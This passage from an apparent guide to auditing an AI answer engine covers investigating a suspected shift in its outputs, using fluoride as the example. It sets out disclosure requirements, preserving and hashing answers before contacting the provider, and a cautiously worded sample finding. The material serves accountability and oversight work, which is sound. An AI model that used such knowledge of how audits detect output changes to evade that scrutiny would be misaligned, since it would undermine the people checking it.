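- the exact questions, dates, accounts, settings and full text of the answers, with volunteers' personal details removed
- the baseline, the judge's instructions and the threshold, with proof that the team fixed them beforehand
- the number of topics tested, including those on which nothing happened
- the size of the shift with its margin of error, and the shifts on control topics and in rival engines
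- each innocent explanation, the check used against it and the result, including checks that the team could not run
- the provider's reply, how long it had to respond, and who paid for the work.

The provider may quietly reverse the change once it hears about the findings, so the team should save the engine's answers and publish a hash of the file before making contact. The team should also repeat the questions afterwards. A sudden return to the old answers is worth reporting, but a company that had just learned of an honest mistake would reverse it too.

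For the fluoride example, with 400 answers from each period and a standard deviation of 30 points, a fair summary might read: "Between 2 and 5 November, this engine's answers moved 12 points against fluoride (95% interval: 8 to 16). Three rival engines moved two points or less. The shift disappeared when we turned web search off. We found no newly planted pages. We do not know who or what changed the choice of sources, and the company did not answer our questions within 48 hours." A headline saying the company had rigged the vote would need support from an internal document or a credible witness.
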